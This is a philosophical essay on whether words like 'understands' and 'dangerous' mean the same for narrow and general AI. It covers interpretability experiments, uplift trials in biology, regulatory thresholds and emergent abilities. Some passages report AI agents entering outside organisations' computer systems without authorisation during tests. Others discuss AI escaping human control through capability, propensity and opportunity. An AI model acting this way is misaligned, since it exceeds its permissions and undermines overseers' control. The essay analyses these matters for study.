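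### One concept made of several uses

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein rejected an assumption made in the debate so far, that "understands" either has one definition that fits every case or has several meanings. He notes in §531 that we speak of understanding a sentence when we could replace it with another that says the same. For example, someone who understands "The shop shuts at six" can tell us that it closes at 6 p.m. He notes that we also speak of understanding a sentence that no other could replace, such as a line of a poem, and a reader who understands the line may insist that any other wording would lose what matters.

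In §532 Wittgenstein asks whether "understanding" has two meanings. He would rather say that both kinds of use together make up its meaning, and so his concept of understanding, and he wants to apply the word to both. He doesn't look for a primary case on which the other depends, so his view isn't the analogical one.

García Rodríguez develops a similar idea about mental words in general. He thinks a process can count as cognitive if it has some features from an open list, such as flexible behaviour, conscious feeling or conceptual content, but no particular feature is required. People have every feature he lists and neurons have only a few, so he considers neurons untypical but not inferior cases of the cognitive. He compares them with cucumbers, which are untypical fruits because we don't eat them for dessert, but are no less fruits than apples are. Figdor accepts this classification and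 regards it as compatible with literalism.

It is hard to say when something has too few features of understanding to count. A thermostat responds to its surroundings and a dictionary contains definitions, but most people would not say that either understands anything. If one feature is enough, the word applies to almost everything. Nobody can show that a use of the word is mistaken, however, if new features can always be added to the list.

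Wittgenstein's view also works best where the different uses of "understands" apply together. A person who can explain a sentence in other words can usually follow an instruction containing it and notice when somebody misuses it, so we seldom have to say which of these abilities we mean. Machines often have one of these abilities without the others, and several authors have responded by naming different kinds of understanding.

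### Kinds of understanding in language models

Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), which is now mainly a record of where it stood when ChatGPT was new. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 language technology researchers. About 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

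Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that people and language models may have different modes of understanding. People rely on concepts and ideas about cause and effect, and they can learn from a few examples. Language models rely on statistical patterns in far more text than anyone could read. Each mode would suit different problems. But this is a difference in mechanism, which doesn't by itself change what "understands" means.

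In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it by what a network has to do internally. The examples in the table come from other researchers' experiments.

| Tier | What the network has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Form one internal feature for the many ways in which a single thing or property appears | A language model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
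| State of the world | Connect features by facts, and keep track of changes | A network that tracks the board in the game Othello |
| Principled | Stop relying on memorised facts and find a compact procedure that produces them | A network that learns a form of addition |

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model processed the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages or pictures of the bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. This result passes McDermott's test, because if we renamed the pattern G1073, amplifying it would still make the model talk about the bridge.

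The Othello network learned only from lists of moves, with no description of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) showed that they could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal in that position. So the network was using the information about the board, and the researchers weren't just reading it into the activity.

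Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 112 plus 3 makes 2. It was trained on only some of the possible sums, which it memorised at first. Later it learned a general method, which was to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles. It could then do sums that were not in its training data.

This tiny network, which can only add on one clock, is an example of the highest tier. A general-purpose model may rank lower on addition by the same standard. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method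 of carrying the 1.

The three tiers apply to narrow and general networks in the same sense, because they are defined by features, facts and procedures, not by the number of tasks. Being general therefore isn't the same as having a higher kind of understanding. A chess engine's network may also reach the second tier. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine, on positions with a clear best line of play. They could use its internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

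Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that a model uses the same knowledge in more than one setting. When Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal representation of Texas led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model also used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

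These results count against the claim that language models only repeat strings of words they have seen. They favour the literalist to some extent, because someone who understands "small" can also use one idea in several languages. They don't refute Searle. He would say that a feature for Texas is just more symbols inside the room, and no discovery about how a program works could show that running a program is enough for understanding. An experiment can, however, show which of the abilities that go with human understanding a system has.

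### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Teachers often test understanding by asking for a definition, which works reasonably well because a student who can explain a concept in her own words can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that can explain a concept can also apply it. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

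Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then looked only at concepts that a model had defined correctly, and asked it to recognise examples, produce its own or edit a text so that it became an example. GPT-4o, for example, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed such a verse with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

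The *potemkin rate* measures how often a model fails to use a concept that it has defined correctly. Where guessing would be right half the time, the formula is:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0 means the model never fails, and a rate of 1 means it does no better than guessing. The average rate for recognising examples was 0.55, which corresponds to an accuracy of 72.5%. The rates for producing and editing examples were both about 0.40.

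The results are easier to describe with the ordinary meaning of "understands" than with a separate meaning for language models. If understanding a concept includes being able to use it, then these models did not fully understand many of the concepts they defined. We would say the same of a student who can recite the definition of irony but can't recognize examples of it. The study does give us a reason to change how we test for understanding. Measurement invariance is again the problem, since a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model than in a student.

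The results also don't fit the view that models understand nothing. An accuracy of 72.5% is poor for somebody who can give the definition, but it is well above guessing, and it looks more like Searle's partial understanding of German than his complete lack of Chinese. Searle would reply that he was never talking about performance. The figures are also already old, because the seven models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in 2024 and early 2025. They don't show how often a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra makes such mistakes.

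A chess engine finds forks, moves in which one piece attacks two others at once, more reliably than any grandmaster, but it can't explain what a fork is. A molecule generator may likewise propose structures that bind to a protein without being able to explain what binding is. A language model may be able to define a fork but overlook one on the board. The engine understands forks better than that model if understanding them means being able to use them, but worse if it means being able to explain them. People who understand forks can normally do both, so until recently speakers hardly ever had to choose between these meanings.

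## What it means to call a system dangerous

A chess engine that never misses a fork is a dangerous opponent in the sense that it is likely to win, which harms no one. The harder questions concern the other meaning of "dangerous", that people may be seriously harmed.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

People who study floods and earthquakes have separate words for several ideas that "dangerous" combines. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets in places the hazard can reach. *Vulnerability* is whatever makes them more likely to suffer harm, such as weak walls. *Risk* is the likelihood of loss in a given period. According to UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the United Nations' list of disaster terms, we can estimate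 risk by combining exposure with the vulnerability and capacity of whoever is exposed.

In the simplest case, we can multiply:

expected deaths per year = chance of a flood × people exposed × chance that each of them dies

Suppose a river has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, 1,000 people live beside it, and a flood would kill 2% of them. The risk, measured in expected deaths, is 0.2 a year. If 900 of the residents move uphill, the risk falls to 0.02, although the river is as much of a hazard as before.

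"The river is dangerous" can therefore mean either that the river could kill people or that it is likely enough to do so. "The virus in the freezer is dangerous, but nobody is in danger" makes sense because its first half is about hazard and its second half is about risk. Philosophers would call a hazard a kind of disposition, like fragility. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it is unlikely to break.

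The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. An AI model is a file of numbers, so by that definition it is not a hazard until somebody runs it. In ordinary speech, we call the model itself dangerous, whether for what it produces, what it helps people do or what it does by itself.

### Dangerous output

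Organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, to explain how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's software generated designs for 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The designs included known chemical weapons, and the company's scoring method predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022 without making or testing any of the molecules.

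The figure of 40,000 counts proposed substances, so it doesn't show how many would be as toxic as predicted or how many anyone could make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that having so many candidates could still help someone make a weapon faster. These views are compatible, because a long list of candidates can save time at one stage of a project that usually fails at a later one.

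Specialised models have since moved from small molecules to whole genomes. Bengio and colleagues describe a biological foundation model (a large model trained on biological data and adaptable to many tasks) that generated a significantly modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people. They also cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about 14% of all the highest-performing tools. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

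The misuse rating took into account both what a tool can do and how easily people can get it. Two copies of the same program could therefore get different ratings if one were free to download and the other were available only inside a laboratory. That makes the rating closer to a measure of risk than of hazard.

### Uplift

An assistant that explains a laboratory procedure may produce only sentences that are also in textbooks. People who call it dangerous are usually thinking of its uplift, or how much it raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the other tools the person has. We can write this as a ratio:

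uplift = chance of success with the AI system / chance of success without it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

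Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three of the trial's core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The uplift, which is the ratio of these rates, is 0.79. That would mean the models made success less likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people succeeded, so one more success among the model users would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put the model users ahead.

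Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is higher than 0.79 partly because it draws on tasks that many people completed. In the cell-growing task, for example, 68.8% of the language model users succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. The language model users also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

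The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The rates they observed were far lower, which left them only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are likely to improve.

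Uplift seems to be larger for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biological tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this study, which had 57 novices, alongside another in which the uplift was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in all three of these experiments, so a model has no single uplift figure, because uplift also depends on the task and the person.

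A ratio also leaves out how likely success was to begin with. If a model raises somebody's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million, its uplift is 4, but the person will still almost certainly fail. A model that raises the chance from 20% to 40% has an uplift of only 2 but is far more worrying. To estimate the risk, we would also need to know how many people try and how much harm each success would do.

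### Uplift compared with what?

Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet. A developer can instead compare its new model with models that people already have, to estimate its *marginal risk*, which is how much its release adds to existing risks. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially increases novices' abilities.

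That conclusion goes further than a comparison between two models can support. If Beam and Kimi K3 had both doubled the novices' chances, the comparison would have shown no difference. Reflection checked the plans against 14 indicators of success, which helps somewhat, but it would have needed a group with no model to measure either model's uplift. Reflection also says that its result is not statistically significant.

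If we judge danger by marginal risk, releasing one model can be dangerous while releasing an identical model later is not. Suppose two companies have identical models, each of which would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. The first company to publish adds two percentage points. If anyone who wants such a model can already use the first one, the second company adds almost nothing, although its model is equally hazardous. The second company can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, and a critic can still truthfully call the model dangerous, because the critic is describing the model rather than the effect of releasing it.

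### Harmful actions

An agent can do harm without giving anyone a dangerous object or useful advice. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents running on their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. No user had to use the agents' output to carry out the break-ins.

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems could escape human control in the most serious way only if three factors were present: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Propensity has no clear counterpart in a molecule generator, which proposes toxic molecules when somebody asks for them. It matters a great deal in an agent, because two agents with the same abilities and access can differ in how often they go beyond their instructions.

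Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise deny that a more capable system is necessarily more dangerous. For harm that a system does by itself, they also consider its autonomy, its access to the outside world, its ability to keep operating and the weakness of its safeguards. They add that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, so these conditions don't cover every kind of danger. Their analysis is conceptual and has no data on how common the conditions are. None of the conditions requires the system to be hostile or conscious, so people can call an agent dangerous without taking a view about its mind.

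### One definition for all three

A simple definition seems to cover the generator, the assistant and the agent. Something is dangerous if it raises the probability of serious harm. More exactly:

x is dangerous in setting S if and only if P(harm with x in S) − P(harm without x in S) > t

- *x* is the system.
- *S* is the setting, including the users, the safeguards and the people who might get hurt.
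- *P* is the probability of serious harm.
- *t* is the standard, the increase that has to be exceeded before we call something dangerous.

A generator can meet this condition when a chemist with bad intentions uses it. An assistant can meet it when it helps a novice past an obstacle, and an agent can meet it when it has access to a hospital's computers. A chess engine adds almost no risk of harm in nearly any setting. The definition doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, so "dangerous" can apply to narrow and general systems in the same sense.

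"Dangerous" can mean the same thing when said of a generator and of an agent, even though a generator leads to harm only if somebody decides to make the molecule, whereas an agent acts. We don't normally treat a difference in how harm comes about as a difference in meaning. In "The knife is dangerous, and so is the dog", the word has the same sense for both, though the knife needs somebody to pick it up and the dog can bite without help.

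The definition does leave things out, and some of them require changes to it.

- *Severity.* Suppose one system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing ten people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. The first raises the probability of serious harm more, but the expected number of deaths is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second.
- *Benefits.* Chemotherapy drugs are dangerous, yet a patient may be less likely to die with them than without them. The definition would call the drugs safe for that patient. To avoid this, we have to look at the harm the drugs themselves could do and leave out the harm they prevent. A biological model that helps to design both vaccines and pathogens needs the same treatment.
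- *Substitutes.* The second of the two identical models raises the probability of disaster hardly at all, because the first is already available.
- *Hazard without exposure.* The virus in the freezer may add almost nothing to the probability of harm today. We call it dangerous because of what would happen if somebody took it out.
- *Responsibility.* The probabilities don't tell us whether to blame the user, the developer or nobody.

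A landslide can be dangerous although nobody is to blame for it, so a definition of "dangerous" doesn't need to cover responsibility, which belongs to moral philosophy and the law. The other omissions show that we need two definitions. In the hazard sense, a thing is dangerous if it could cause serious harm in settings we have reason to consider. In the risk sense, it is dangerous if the harm it is likely to cause in its actual setting, taking severity into account, is above some standard. Both senses apply to generators, assistants and agents, so the ambiguity causes confusion but doesn't distinguish narrow systems from general ones.

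### Does "dangerous" work like "healthy"?

We call models, deployments, users and outputs dangerous, as we call dogs, food and urine healthy. We can use Aquinas's definition test to find out whether one of these is dangerous in the primary sense.

| What we call dangerous | What we mean | Does this mention another dangerous thing? |
|---|---|---|
| A poison | It kills people in small amounts | No |
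| A molecule drawn on a screen | It shows the structure of such a poison | Yes, the poison |
| A molecule generator | It proposes such structures | Yes, the poison |
| A malicious user | He wants to kill people and has some means of doing so | No |
| An assistant | It makes such a user more likely to succeed | Yes, the user |
| An agent | It may itself act in ways that seriously hurt people | No |
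| A deployment | It gives such an agent the access it needs | Yes, the agent |

The program itself poisons nobody, and we call it dangerous because of the poison, so the generator looks like a clear case of extrinsic denomination. But the dog's health was the only starting point in the earlier example, whereas three rows of the table mention no other dangerous thing. An analogist would have to say that an assistant's danger comes from its user, a generator's from a chemical, and an agent's from the agent itself. "Dangerous" would then have a different primary case for each route.

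A simpler explanation is that every row describes something that could contribute to serious harm, which we can say without referring to a primary case. The same approach failed for "healthy", because "related to health" also covers poisons and hospitals. "Could contribute to serious harm" has less of this problem. It may be a little too broad, since electricity and roads also contribute to harm, but requiring a minimum level of contribution would exclude most such cases.

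The entries still have an order, with the generator before the drawing, the drawing before the poison and the poison before the death. This is Avicenna's order of before and after, in which things can share one notion. So although the poison is the nearest cause of the harm, it is not the only thing that is dangerous in the full sense. The order helps us choose where to intervene, because a government can interrupt the chain at different points by restricting the generator, the ingredients or the sale of laboratory equipment.

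What "dangerous" primarily describes also depends on whether we mean hazard or risk. If we mean hazard, the word most obviously applies first to whatever does the injuring, such as a poison or an agent. Risk belongs first to a whole situation, because it depends on who is exposed and how well protected they are. A model therefore has no level of risk by itself, just as the risk from a river depends on who lives beside it.

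### Is danger a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, we can't ask or answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is on the web page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. Their argument about misuse can be set out in steps:

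1. Whether a piece of output is harmful usually depends on how somebody uses it.
2. A model usually has no access to the facts about how somebody will use its output.
3. So a model usually can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. A model that had to prevent all misuse would therefore have to refuse a great many harmless requests, such as every request for an email.
5. So defences against misuse must mostly be outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

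They make the same point about biology. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering. They allow exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and other failures.

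The second step was stronger in 2024 than it is now. An agent that can open links and read files may be able to see the fake web page, and a company can review a user's whole history. But a careful criminal can still split the work into innocent-looking parts and give each to a different model, so the step still holds in many cases.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, its conclusion is only about where to put defences, and a model could still be hazardous in itself. A virus is dangerous even if a lock on the laboratory door is the best protection against it. In reply to the practical question, Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. This leaves open what kind of property danger is.

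In her work on dispositions, the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick describes a key that can open a certain door but loses that power if somebody changes the lock, even though the key stays the same. Some of a thing's powers therefore depend on its surroundings. A model's power to break into computers is one of these, because it shrinks when people repair the flaws in their software. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a danger is not a property of the model alone.

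The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some abilities would make a model hazardous in nearly any setting in which people could use it. An example is the ability to guide an untrained person through every stage of making a contagious pathogen. The title of *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) fits this view, because "capabilities of concern" attaches the concern to what a model can do, while "dual-use" allows that people may also use the ability well.

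Whether any existing model is a master key of this sort is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 later did better than 94% of experts on a written test of solving problems with virology procedures, which suggests that models can supply some practical knowledge as well. But o3 was also among the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where most people failed and the models were of modest use in laboratory work.

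This account fits Anthropic's decision to limit who can use Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but fewer safeguards. If danger depended on the setting alone, Anthropic would have no more reason to worry about this model than about a chess engine. The safeguards lower the risk, but the underlying ability is still there if somebody removes them.

### How rules fix the word

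A legislator who wants to regulate dangerous AI has to replace the vague standard *t* with something officials can check. One common substitute is the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

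Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion letters of DNA takes about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, assuming one token per letter and six operations per parameter for each token. That is about 20 times the order's biological threshold but only about a fiftieth of its general one.

The two American thresholds apply different standards, but the meaning of "dangerous" is the same in both, as with "tall" for children and adults. The order targeted models that might seriously threaten security, and its drafters evidently expected a model trained on biological sequences to reach that point with less computation.

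Even in the order, the number of operations is a sign of possible danger, not the meaning of "dangerous". Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had chosen 10^26 rather arbitrarily. The EU uses 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose rather than dangerous, so the number alone isn't enough to show what a rule is about.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though a company can argue that its model is an exception. "Systemic risk" does differ from "dangerous" in meaning, and not only in the standard a model must meet. The Act defines it as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a narrow model such as a molecule generator can't qualify, however dangerous it is. Training compute is meant to indicate what a model can do, but the Act also treats a model's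 reach as relevant. It presumes a high impact on the EU's market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model.

The line between narrow and general therefore matters more under the EU's rule than under the American one. Bengio and colleagues count a biological foundation model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to a wide variety of tasks within biology, but a model that generates only DNA would probably fail the European Commission's test, which is based on a model's outputs. Whether such a model can count as posing "systemic risk" may then depend on how its tasks are counted rather than on how much harm it could do.

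AI companies define their thresholds by what a model can do in a particular field. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

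| Threshold | Whom the model could help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High", biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known threats |
| OpenAI "Critical", biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the making of a regulated or new one |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Create and use known kinds of weapon |
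| Anthropic CB-2 | Teams with expert members | Create and use new weapons far more destructive than known ones |

The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds differ in the person, the task and the size of the disaster. A specialised biological model that only experts can operate might help them design something new but be useless to novices. It would then have the ability that CB-2 describes without the one that CB-1 describes. So the thresholds describe different properties, rather than different amounts of the same one. "Dangerous" still needs only one meaning, since either property could contribute to serious harm, just as a car may be dangerous because of its brakes or its tyres.

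OpenAI also sets its levels separately for each field. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, but that rating does not measure whether Astra can help anyone make a biological virus. "High" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology share the general definition and the minimum size of disaster. This does not imply that the two are equally dangerous, because OpenAI has not put break-ins and pathogens on a common scale.

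OpenAI's definition of "High" for biology compares the model with the tools that people had in 2021. This avoids the problem of the identical models, because both are measured against the same tools. But as years pass, a model may count as High for giving help that people can easily get elsewhere. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 uses a baseline that changes with each new release. Two companies using these different baselines could get the same test results and disagree about whether a model gives material uplift, even though they mean the same thing by "uplift".

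Companies sometimes apply a label before they know that a model has the ability the label describes. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as High in 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In these cases the companies lowered the standard of proof without changing what the labels mean.

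## When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

Legislators and AI companies set thresholds on continuous scales, such as the amount of computing used in training. A model just above a threshold may differ very little from one just below it. But sometimes a change in degree does seem to produce something new, as when water gets hot enough to boil.

### How heat grows

Scotus's intrinsic modes explain what it is for a quality to have a degree, but not how that degree changes. The problem goes back to Aristotle. *The Question of Intensive Magnitudes According to Some Jesuits* explains that he allowed only some qualities to vary in degree. Heat, sweetness, virtue and anger can, but geometrical shapes can't, since no triangle is more triangular than another.

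Suppose a pan of water warms up on a stove. Medieval philosophers had two main theories of what happens to its heat:

- *Addition.* The water keeps the heat it had and gains further parts of heat, which join the old ones in a single form.
- *Succession.* At each moment the water loses the heat it had and receives a new, more intense heat in its place.

Walter Burley, who wrote in the 1320s, was probably the best-known defender of succession, but the theory is older, as Solère points out in *Dominican Debates on the Intensification of Qualities*. Dietrich of Freiberg also defended succession. According to Conolly's *Dietrich of Freiburg on the Succession of Forms* (2014), Dietrich argued that a quality, unlike a substance, can't vary while remaining one and the same individual. Gregory of Rimini defended addition against Burley, and *Gregory of Rimini on the Intension and Remission of Corporeal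 Forms* (2014) describes his approach as highly quantitative. Historians usually assume that addition won the argument in the fourteenth century and so prepared the way for modern physics, but the historian Sylvain Roudaut challenges this assumption.

According to the addition view, water that goes from lukewarm to hot keeps the heat it had and gains more, while according to the succession view, a new heat entirely replaces the old one. Even if succession is right, "hot" need not change its meaning, because both heats can be heat in the same sense, just as a dog and the puppy that replaces it are both dogs.

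Duns Scotus reports another opinion, that differences of degree lie in how a subject has a form, such as heat, and not in the form itself. On this view, the water becomes hotter because it is better disposed to receive heat or because less cold impedes it. Similarly, a model may do more after its developers remove a restriction, although its underlying ability hasn't grown.

Developers can improve an AI system by training the same network further or by replacing it with a larger one. Even within one network, a new method may replace an old one. For example, the network that added on a clock face stopped relying on memorised sums and began using a different procedure as its score rose. So we can't tell from a rising score whether a system has more of the same ability or a different ability that does the same job better.

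### Adler's distinctions

In a 1967 book, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler asked whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind, and set out the possible answers. Two things differ in *degree* if both have some property and one has more of it, as when one runway is longer than another. They differ in *kind* if one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle does not.

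Adler further divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. A difference in kind is *superficial* if an underlying difference in degree explains it. His later book *Intellect* gives the example of ice, water and steam. We can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in steam, but all three consist of the same molecules, moving in different ways and at different speeds. One changes into another when the temperature crosses a threshold. A difference in kind is *radical* if no threshold in an underlying degree is enough to explain it. Adler hesitated to give an example from nature below human beings, because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference in degree.

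Economos's 1968 RAND Corporation paper, *Identity and "The Difference"*, also takes from Adler's book the idea that some differences in kind are only *apparent*. They are large differences in degree that look like differences in kind because nothing in between happens to exist. She objects that Adler's definitions are too broad. By his account, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Unless we restrict which properties count, his account also implies that everything differs radically from everything else, because no two things have exactly the same position in space and time.

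Adler's classes can be applied to narrow and general AI, with different evidence for each.

| Difference between narrow and general AI | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Degree | Narrow systems have some of everything that general ones have, and a series of systems fills the gap |
| Apparent difference in kind | The gap is wide, but developers can fill it by building systems of intermediate range |
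| Superficial difference in kind | General systems have an ability that narrow ones lack, and it appears when some measurable quantity passes a threshold |
| Radical difference in kind | General systems have an ability that narrow ones lack, and no threshold in any such quantity explains it |

If generality is only the number of tasks a system can do, narrow and general systems differ only in degree. A chess engine does one task, an agent does thousands, and some systems fall in between, such as DeepMind's Gato from 2022, a single network that played video games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm.

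But an agent can also take a request in ordinary language for a task that nobody prepared it for. A chess engine can't, and more chess training wouldn't help, because it has no way to take in a sentence. Strictly read, Adler's definition makes this difference radical, since it comes from design and not from a threshold. Economos's objection applies here, because by the same definition a toaster with a timer would differ radically from one without. It is more informative to compare small and large language models of the same design, which differ mainly in how much training and how many parameters they have.

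Adler noticed that evidence for these classes is lopsided. In an August 1967 lecture, *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, he discussed Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He said that a machine's success would show that humans differ only superficially in kind from the rest of nature, while repeated failures would only make a radical difference more probable, since the next machine might succeed.

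### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

Language models have provided a test case. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They compared such changes to phase transitions in physics, such as boiling. For instance, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at that size.

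One of their cases supports Adler's point about failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing, so the apparent limit of the design turned out to depend on scale.

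Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way researchers score answers produces most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, then:

chance of a perfect answer = p^L

For a 20-token answer, this gives the following figures.

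| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Between the second row and the last, accuracy per token rises by only nine percentage points, while the chance of a perfect answer rises by 70. This jump doesn't require a sudden change inside the model. The first row shows why small models seem to lack an ability altogether. A model that gets half its tokens right would produce a perfect answer about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with a thousand questions.

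Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In Adler's terms, the small models differed from the large ones in degree, because they had a little of the ability that Wei and colleagues thought they lacked. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

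Sudden jumps on multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since the model only has to pick one option. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right one a probability of 0.49 and full marks if it gives it 0.51. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any test that reports only whether a score has passed a threshold can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

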